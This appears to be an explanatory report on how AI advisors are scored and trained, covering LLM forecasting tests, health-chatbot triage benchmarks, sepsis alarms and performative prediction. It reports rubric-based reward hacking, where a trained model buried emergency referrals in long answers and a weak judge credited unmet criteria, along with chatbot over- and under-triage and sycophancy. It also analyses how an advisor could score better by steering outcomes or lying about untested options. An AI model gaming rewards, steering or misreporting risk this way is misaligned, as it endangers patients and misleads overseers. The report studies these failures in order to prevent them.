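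Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the COVID-19 forecasts and reduced the problem for measles, but did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts. When the researchers asked four of the models what was happening in each country at the time, 46 of the 48 answers identified the inflation crisis. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it to set sensible percentiles. An explicit hint that conditions might change made the hyperinflation forecasts worse.

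Most of the forecasts from numerical series also used the lowest available reasoning effort. Longer reasoning might keep a model from forecasting more infections than there are people. The researchers tried extended reasoning with three strong models on a smaller set of measles seasons. It improved GPT-5.1's forecasts at 8 and 12 weeks but made little difference for any of the three models at 16 and 20 weeks. In the game, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned, compared with −0.42 overall. Low reasoning effort is therefore probably not the cause, though the other models still need the same check.

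### Results on newer models

The November paper tested 24 models, including stronger ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that more capable models tended to forecast better, not worse. The correlation between ability and forecasting skill, as measured by the CRPS, was +0.59 in Freeciv, where it was positive at every horizon, and +0.75 in simulated epidemics.

The older models did not show the problem in this test either. Among the nine models that appear in both studies, the published Freeciv scores give a correlation of about +0.5. This suggests that the change in the test matters more than the change in the models, though nine models are too few for a firm conclusion.

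The new tests leave much less room for runaway forecasts. About four fifths of the numerical Freeciv questions now concern running totals, such as technologies discovered or cities captured, which normally can't fall. In the May study, stronger models already did slightly better on such quantities. The new epidemics last only 60 days, and the instructions give the transmission rate and a population of 5,000, which should make forecasts of millions of cases unlikely. The November results therefore fit the explanation from May, but they don't show whether the newest models would still extend an unlabelled, accelerating series to absurdly high values. No independent group appears to have published a test of this.

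Stronger models can forecast better than weaker ones and still forecast poorly. In Freeciv, a simple formula added the typical changes from other games to the current value. The best model's excess CRPS, its error beyond that of a perfect forecast, was almost six times the formula's, though the models did not see the data from other games that the formula used. In the epidemics, most models also did worse than a forecast made by putting the figures in the instructions into the standard equations. The seven that did better were mostly among the strongest.

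Lee and colleagues also tested yes-or-no forecasts of rare events, using the city simulator Micropolis. They replayed each city's future 1,000 times to measure how often each event happened. On 940 questions where the event happened in at most 5% of the replays, the true frequency averaged 1.5%. All 24 models overstated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, though stronger models overstated it less.

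Some of this exaggeration arises because the researchers selected questions with a low true frequency, which the models couldn't know from the city report. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but the risk of a plane crash is 2% in one and 10% in the other. A calibrated forecast for both is 6%, but the test includes only the 2% city, where that forecast is too high. The models' average forecasts therefore don't directly measure alarmism.

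Eight models also overstated these rare events more when they answered one question at a time, by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points when they answered 50 together. The instructions gave 0.65 as an example answer, which probably contributed to the difference. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that answer to a quarter of the questions it received one at a time. Excluding all answers of 0.65 reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A developer who tests an advisor with long lists of questions could therefore underestimate how alarmist it will be when a user asks only one.

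### Testing a worst-case estimate

An advisor can pass a test of yes-or-no questions and still give a town a wildly exaggerated worst case. The rewards used to train models on news questions don't penalize this error either, because a reward for the probability that an outcome exceeds a threshold doesn't depend on how far above the threshold the advisor's upper estimate lies.

The May study recommends either a score that covers the whole range, such as the CRPS, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. In its measles results, however, the Brier score favored stronger models at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. A tester who takes thresholds from past outbreaks could therefore miss the problem. The thresholds should be well above anything on record, and the tester should check calibration there, because the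 Brier penalty is so small. If an advisor gives each of 30 independent outbreaks a 10% chance of exceeding a very high threshold, and none does, the forecasts are probably exaggerated, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 4% of the time.

The CRPS penalizes the exaggeration directly, but a single absurd figure can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. In the invented example, B's score is 71 times as bad as A's. Scoring the logarithm of the number of cases instead still rewards honest percentiles, and B's score is then only 25% worse than A's (0.52 against 0.42). But a log scale also reduces the penalty for an advisor that misses a huge outbreak. For a hospital whose costs rise with every extra patient, the ordinary scale is closer to the real loss.

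An advisor could have the right share of outcomes exceed its 90th percentile by stating a million for nine outbreaks in ten and zero for the tenth, so counting them would not be enough. The pinball loss penalizes such estimates, and scoring each percentile separately shows whether the errors are in the bad case or in the central forecast. Testers should include booms that continued as well as booms that collapsed. An advisor tested only on collapses would learn to keep its upper estimates low, and most upper estimates for measles were already too low.

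## Chatbots that advise whether to seek emergency care

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot's makers seldom learn what happened to a user who asked whether chest pain could wait until morning, so they have to rely on judges to decide which advice to reward, whereas epidemic forecasts can be graded once the epidemic ends.

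### Rewards from judges

In preference training, people compare two answers and choose the one they like better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, and its predictions become the chatbot's reward. The raters don't know what was wrong with the patient. The chatbot can do well by reassuring everyone if raters usually prefer a comforting answer, or by sending everyone to the hospital if they think a responsible answer always mentions it. Simple scores for tornado warnings can likewise reward a forecaster who never warns or always warns.

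Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for a possible heart attack gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. It gives 5 points each for explaining the likely cause, listing other symptoms to watch for, describing the tests a hospital might do and suggesting questions for the doctor. An answer that does everything except tell the user to call an ambulance earns 20 of the 30 points, while an answer that says only "Call an ambulance now" earns 10.

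### HealthBench's emergency questions

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Some criteria deduct points for things an answer should not do.

One group of conversations tests emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 453 of these that a majority of physicians had placed in a single category: 139 emergent, 180 conditionally emergent and 134 non-emergent. In an emergent case, a good answer clearly refers the user to emergency care and doesn't bury the referral in other text. In a conditionally emergent case, the right advice depends on facts the user hasn't given, so the chatbot should ask for them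 or explain which ones would make it an emergency. In a non-emergent case, the user doesn't need emergency care.

In September 2026, You et al. asked five models to sort the conversations into these categories. OpenAI's GPT Sol did best overall, recognizing 76% of the conditional cases and wrongly choosing immediate emergency care for 3 of the 134 non-emergent ones. Jev, a model trained to give probabilities for a fixed set of actions, recognized 86% of the conditional cases and chose immediate emergency care for none of the non-emergent ones. These results measure how well the models classify a case, which is easier than writing a good answer to the user.

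The middle category also reduces what a model gains by calling every case an emergency. Such a model would be right in only 31% of the 453 conversations. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted most of the same conversations into four levels of urgency, partly using new ratings from emergency physicians. Of the 250 that had one clear answer, 188 belonged at the highest level. A model that always chose that level would therefore be right 75% of the time, only four percentage points below the 79% average of the 12 models tested.

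Physicians often disagree about these answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports disagreement in 25.8% of gradings on emergency referrals, compared with 22.5% overall.

### How rubric training buries a warning

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral was clear.

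The trained model's answers were four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model had learned a third way to exploit its judges, by including advice for every possibility and leaving the user to work out which applied.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

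Limiting the length of answers hardly helped. Grouping related criteria, and giving points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to between 35 and 37, still far below the untrained model's score. Points from one group could still offset failure in another. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this for emergencies by recording a critical safety error separately, so that points cannot cancel it. It also gives no credit for just naming several places to seek care.

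A weak judge can also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited the model with newly meeting. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, but judges not shown the rubric still preferred the model's answers from before training.

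### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a comment played the symptoms down or up, which gave 960 responses.

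Half the cases had a single correct level of urgency, set by three physicians:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait for an appointment in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). Giving advice less urgent than the case requires is called under-triage. ChatGPT Health also gave overly urgent advice, or over-triaged, in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

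The emergency figure applies much less broadly than it seems to, because its four cases cover only two conditions: an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in a separate test with 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the original test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models in four formats:

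| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In free text, every supposed miss was advice to get care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours". Most answers also depended on something the patient could check, such as a glucose reading. A physician who reviewed a sample did not agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

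This is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches them reliably, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. Free text also raised the measured miss rate, so the forced letter can't fully explain the misses.

### Other chatbots err in both directions

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found a strong tendency toward alarm. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses, or 5.5%. Of all 786 errors, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. (Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.)

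The chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in their thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. Adjusting each chatbot's thresholds improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies, even on newly worded messages about the same cases. Asking the chatbots how confident they were did not help, because they reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

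A short instruction can also change a chatbot's threshold for recommending care. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 descriptions of symptoms, with and without a request to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With the request, the share of patients who needed professional care but weren't told to seek it fell from 31% to 14% on average. The share who were told to seek it unnecessarily, or before the model had enough information, rose from 41% to 49%. Even with the request, the models asked for more information in only a third of the cases where that was the right response.

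You et al. found the same weakness in Jev, which identified only 3 of the 37 cases that had too little information. When they asked it separately whether each case had enough information, it correctly answered no for 36 of the 37, but it also answered no for 54 of the 98 cases that had enough.

Over-triage can affect people's decisions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomized trial in which people judged cases before and after using ChatGPT. The share of cases suitable for self-care that they recognized fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The share of emergencies they recognized rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

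### Does training make chatbots too reassuring?

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, is a plausible result of preference training. It would be dangerous for a user who hopes their chest pain is harmless. The ChatGPT Health study tested something similar by adding comments such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

When two neighboring levels of urgency were acceptable, the comments raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasize that most shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and some of the comments were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. The comments had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer. A friend's comments can thus sway chatbots, but this experiment is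 weak evidence that they make chatbots complacent.

Linzmayer and colleagues found the clearest sign of excessive reassurance. They tested each model twice on 527 clear cases, once by asking it to choose a level of urgency and once by letting it reply normally. All 12 models under-triaged more often when they replied normally. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate, for example, rose from 7% to 26%, while its over-triage rate fell from 8% to 3%. A common failure in emergencies was to suggest calling the doctor or visiting urgent care first, and to explain only later when to go to the emergency department.

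Preference training could have taught the models this gentler manner, but the study didn't compare them before and after that training. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training, by contrast, makes chatbots overcautious. A developer could test both ideas by running the same cases through each version of a model saved during training.

### Matched cases with stated costs

A test should check whether the chatbot can distinguish between patients who describe similar symptoms. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who says only "I feel dizzy". If the user adds that one side of their body is weak, they may be having a stroke, and the chatbot should send them to emergency care. If they add that they had skipped a meal and quickly recovered, self-care advice may be enough. If they add neither fact, the chatbot should ask for more information. A tester can require the right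 response to all three messages, so that a chatbot fails if it always gives the same advice or always lists every possibility.

Getting every message right for a patient is a much harder standard than getting a single message right. When Hua and colleagues followed patients through successive messages, models given the short request were right on 58% of messages but got every message right for only 35% of patients.

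Requiring a perfect set treats all errors as equally bad, so a reward also needs costs. Let M be the harm from telling someone with an emergency to wait, and F the cost of an unnecessary emergency visit. Suppose a share π of real users with these symptoms have an emergency. If the chatbot sends a share h of emergencies and a share f of other cases to the emergency department, its average cost is

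$$\pi M(1-h) + (1-\pi)Ff.$$

The psychiatric study provides realistic values, because it included one case at each level of urgency for each of 28 kinds of patient. The chatbots sent 94.5% of emergencies to immediate care, along with 47.6% of patients who could have waited a day or two. The table gives the average harm per patient if a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which counts as 1.

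| Strategy | Half the patients have an emergency | 1 in 20 has an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Send no one | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Average chatbot in the study | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Matched pairs contain as many emergencies as non-emergencies. If a developer used these penalties without adjusting for that, sending everyone to emergency care would score better than the average chatbot, and training could teach a chatbot to send everyone. Weighting each case by how common it is among real users fixes this. In the last column, the chatbot's penalty is almost half that of sending everyone or sending no one. Developers could set the reward to the penalty for the better of those two strategies minus the chatbot's own penalty, so that a chatbot earns a positive reward only by distinguishing emergencies from non-emergencies.

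Some pairs of cases should differ only in a detail that shouldn't change the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health about a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. In other pairs, the irrelevant detail can be a friend's reassurance.

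Physicians need to label each version of a case separately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the original test removed laboratory results from its emergency cases but kept the same labels, although the remaining symptoms might justify different advice. Even careful labeling won't always give one answer, since emergency physicians disagreed substantially on 217 of the 914 cases Linzmayer and colleagues collected. A developer could reward a chatbot for matching how physicians' opinions split, but that would teach it how often physicians recommend the emergency department rather than how often patients come to harm.

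## Sepsis alarms: warnings that change the outcome

Hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, while makers of health chatbots seldom learn what happened to the people they advised. The difficulty for hospitals is that a warning, such as a sepsis alarm, often leads to treatment, which changes the outcome. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and earlier treatment works better. Many hospitals therefore use software that keeps recalculating each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high.

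### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of the stays but detected only 33% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its alerts were correct, compared with the 7% expected from flagging stays at random. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated in time.

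Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the model found discrimination scores from 0.47 to 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5.

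Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems.

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
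| Discrimination | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a detection rate of 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model is clearly better, but most of its alarms are still false. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. One health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 to detect 60% of cases, and another had to set it at 37, so the same score means different things at different health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the revised model, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original.

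### Do the alarms save lives?

The largest randomized trial suggests that a sepsis alarm can reduce deaths. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) studied 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Their alarm used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. At first the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone. The researchers then turned on the visible alerts in five wards at a time, in random order. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days.

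According to Critical Care Reviews, the unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. Some adjustment is reasonable because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19, but the result depends on getting that adjustment right. Patients on wards with visible alerts were also more likely to need dialysis or similar treatment, and to catch *C. difficile*, an infection that antibiotics can trigger.

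The evidence for machine-learning alarms is weaker. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments in San Diego before and after they introduced a model called COMPOSER. Deaths among sepsis patients fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers estimated that the death rate would have risen to 11.4% without the model, so they put the benefit at 1.9 percentage points. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant decrease.

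Their figures also show that the number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, so deaths per day barely changed. If the alarm led doctors to identify milder cases, the death rate could fall without the alarm saving any lives. The patients' median severity was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

An inaccurate alarm can still be useful if somebody acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients that combined Epic's original model with automatic messages to a pharmacist. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. In another trial, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback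 on Early-Sepsis Care*, pages to doctors increased the share of patients who received the recommended care from 17.1% to 22.7%. Death rates were 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without, although a trial of 1,377 patients could easily miss a difference of two percentage points. Some alarms probably save lives, but nobody has shown this for Epic's revised model.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in how readily staff respond to an alert after seeing it many times, even though the alert is as reliable as before. It is a common explanation for why doctors dismiss computer warnings about drug allergies. Doctors at two large medical centers overrode 83.3% of these warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful doctor would override nine alerts in ten if nine in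 ten were false. Fatigue is as hard to establish in hospitals as it is for tornado warnings.

Staff often respond to sepsis alarms. In the Saudi trial, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%. In San Diego, nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them, and that share did not change noticeably over five months. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, partly because COMPOSER labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and does not raise an alarm for them.

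Clinicians can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. On the Saudi wards with visible alerts, only 14.2% of flagged patients had their blood lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, tested within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% on the wards with silent alerts.

If false alarms do cause fatigue, each one makes the next alarm less effective, in addition to taking time to check. The hospital should then raise its warning threshold. Training the model to state lower risks would also reduce alarms, but its probabilities would no longer be calibrated.

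### A correct alarm that looks four times too high

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same symptoms, and 20% would develop sepsis without early treatment. Treatment lowers the risk to 5%, and staff treat everyone whose estimated risk is at least 10%. A model trained on records from before the alarm existed correctly estimates their untreated risk at 20%. The staff treat all 1,000 patients, and 50 develop sepsis.

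The model appears to have predicted 200 cases, four times as many as occurred. Its Brier score on these records is 0.07, worse than the 0.0475 that a forecast of 5% would have scored. Retraining the model on the latest year's records will therefore teach it to forecast 5%.

| Model | Stated risk | Do staff treat? | Sepsis cases that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | Yes | 50 |
| After first retraining | 5% | No | 200 |
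| After second retraining | 20% | Yes | 50 |

The first retraining stops the alarms and causes 150 extra cases. The second restores the alarms, and a third would stop them again. Each new version fits the previous year's records perfectly but is wrong about the year the hospital uses it. Training on all past records only delays the problem, because after one year without alarms and three with them, the average rate in the records is 8.75% and the model stops warning.

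Liley, Emerson and colleagues proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that repeated retraining can lead to this kind of oscillation. Retraining can also settle on a forecast that includes the effect of its own warning. Suppose staff give more treatment when the predicted risk x is higher, so that the actual risk is 20% − 0.75x. Successive models then predict 20%, 5%, 16.3% and 7.8%, and eventually settle at 11.4%. The model looks calibrated because this figure matches the outcomes, but 114 patients a year develop sepsis, compared with 50 when the model predicted 20%.

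Successful treatment can make an alarm's risk estimates look too high, but hospital records can also make an alarm look too accurate. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alarm that prompts both orders could help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the revised model look more accurate than it is, though the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after hospitals introduced it.

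### When a proper score rewards steering

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Let f(x) be the actual probability of the event when the advisor states a probability of x. The forecast is self-consistent if f(x) = x.

Sometimes no such forecast exists. In the hospital that treats everyone at 10% or above, any forecast of at least 10% leads to a risk of 5%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 20%, so every forecast is wrong. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists, but there may be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw more money when the stated risk is higher, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would match the risk it produces.

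Proper scores reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, the expected Brier penalty is

$$(x-f(x))^2 + f(x)\,(1-f(x)).$$

The last term measures how unpredictable the event is. The advisor normally can't change this term, but here it can improve its score by making the event more predictable. The table shows the result for the hospital where the actual risk is 20% − 0.75x.

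| Stated risk | Actual risk | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (self-consistent) | 11.4% | 0.101 |
| 20% (the risk without treatment) | 5% | 0.070 |
| 23% (best score) | 2.75% | 0.068 |

The best-scoring forecast is more than eight times the risk that results, and also overstates the risk without treatment. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast does not earn the best score.

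In this hospital, the steering happens to help patients because healthy patients are also predictable. The bank example shows that this is luck. There, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and both have a Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score gives the advisor no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank safe.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found that certain proper scores can keep the error as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But these scores reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast poorly over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

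The training method determines which error an advisor learns. If developers reward it based on live outcomes that its forecasts have influenced, it can learn to steer those outcomes, and in the example it would forecast 23%. If they repeatedly retrain it on past records, it has no incentive to steer, but its forecast settles at 11.4%. Doctors deciding whether to treat need to know the 20% risk without treatment, and neither method trains the advisor to estimate it. Training on news questions mostly avoids both errors, because nobody acts on the forecasts before the events happen.

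### Forecasting the risk under each action

The advisor could instead say that the risk is 20% without treatment and 5% with it. This is more useful because it tells the doctor how much the treatment would help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that correct forecasts of this kind always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. That condition fails if nurses watch flagged patients more closely even when nobody gives antibiotics. The forecast would then have to include closer observation as one of the actions.

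Such forecasts are hard to learn from ordinary records because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest. Untreated patients were healthier to begin with, so their outcomes understate the risk of leaving a typical patient untreated.

Scoring can also reward an advisor for lying, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. Suppose a patient has a 95% risk of death without surgery and a 50% risk with it. If the advisor reports both risks honestly, the surgeon operates, and the advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it falsely puts the risk with surgery at 97%, the surgeon doesn't operate. The false forecast is then never tested, and the honest forecast of 95% has an expected penalty of only 0.0475. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar example, in which lying about the better option reduces the penalty from 0.25 to 0.19.

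One solution is to reward the advisor for the patient's survival. This gives it a strong incentive to recommend the surgery but little incentive to state accurate probabilities, because any pair of probabilities that favors surgery earns the same reward. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a small proper score for the chosen action makes the advisor report its honest estimate for that action too. The added score must be smaller than the difference in value between the two actions, or the advisor could again gain by steering the decision. The score still can't ensure an honest estimate for the action not taken.

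Rewarding honest forecasts about both actions requires some randomization. In a method by Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker sometimes randomly takes the less favored action, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If surgeons operated on 95% of these patients and randomly left 5% without surgery, the score for an unoperated patient would be multiplied by 20. On average, both forecasts then count equally whatever the advisor recommends, and falsely saying 97% adds 0.22 to the penalty. No hospital could ethically do this with surgery that prevents almost half of deaths, so the method suits only decisions where the better option is uncertain or the stakes are low.

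### Withholding a few alarms

Withholding an alarm is less drastic than withholding treatment, because doctors can still notice that the patient is ill. Suppose the hospital in the example hides the alarm for 50 of its 1,000 patients, chosen at random. If doctors treat none of them early, about 10 will develop sepsis, seven or eight more than if the alarm had been shown. The estimated risk would be around 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that 5% is much too low. Retraining on these patients alone would keep the alarm working.

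Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied how many people to leave without alarms. Leaving out too few makes the updated model inaccurate, while leaving out too many deprives more people of useful warnings. They proved that, with a well-chosen number, the total harm can grow in proportion to only the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the total harm, or half as much per person.

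Whether withholding alarms is ethical depends mainly on what people already know about them. The trial of pages to doctors withheld the pages for 707 patients when it was unclear whether they helped. Once good evidence shows that an alarm saves lives, withholding it just to improve the model is much harder to justify. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding alarms only near the warning threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of acting are roughly equal. Or it could withhold none and compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it. But neither approach would show whether the model exaggerates the danger for patients far above the threshold.

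### Running the alarm silently

A hospital can test the model before it goes live, which avoids withholding an alarm that is already in use. During the test period, the software records its forecasts but staff don't see them, so the outcomes show what happens without the alarm. The Saudi trial used such a period for comparison on every ward.

Many patients are treated even when their alerts are silent. On the wards with silent alerts, 72% of flagged patients received new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 81% on the wards with visible alerts. A silent test therefore measures the risk under usual care, which is the right baseline for deciding whether to add an alarm but understates the risk of leaving patients untreated. Staff can also see some alerts for patients in the silent group. They acknowledged alerts for about 12% of flagged patients in that group, probably in part because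 patients moved between wards.

Silent records go out of date as patients and treatments change, and hospitals may be unwilling to turn off an alarm to collect new records. Wong and colleagues could not test both Epic models silently because the hospitals relied on them for care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes using statistical methods to account for the treatments that followed each alarm. These methods avoid withholding alarms, but they generally work only if the records include the main reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

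These remedies are much less useful for rare disasters. If an advisor says that a dam has a 0.5% chance of failing with a full reservoir and a 0.05% chance with a lowered one, no responsible engineer would keep randomly chosen reservoirs full to check these estimates. Even if one did, too few dams would fail for anyone to learn much, and silent forecasts from before anyone used the advisor would have the same problem. If engineers always lower the reservoir when warned, the advisor could exaggerate the danger of a full one for decades without any outcome contradicting it.

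## Forecasts of global catastrophe, by people and by AI ensembles

Engineers could eventually detect an advisor who exaggerated the danger by leaving enough reservoirs full and seeing what happened. An advisor who understates the risk of human extinction can't be caught this way, because nobody would be left to grade the forecast if extinction happened. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to a manager who asks an expert for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm can't pay the expert, so the most profitable answer is zero whatever the true risk. The problem arises when a forecast can be graded only if the event doesn't happen. If a tester instead grades one forecast in ten, chosen at random, honesty still earns the best expected score under a proper scoring rule.

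Researchers therefore need another standard for judging forecasts of global catastrophe. They have tried using other forecasters' opinions, imperfect signals of the truth, the laws of probability, and smaller events that happen sooner.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked from June to October and could earn money by persuading one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

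| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | about 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months.

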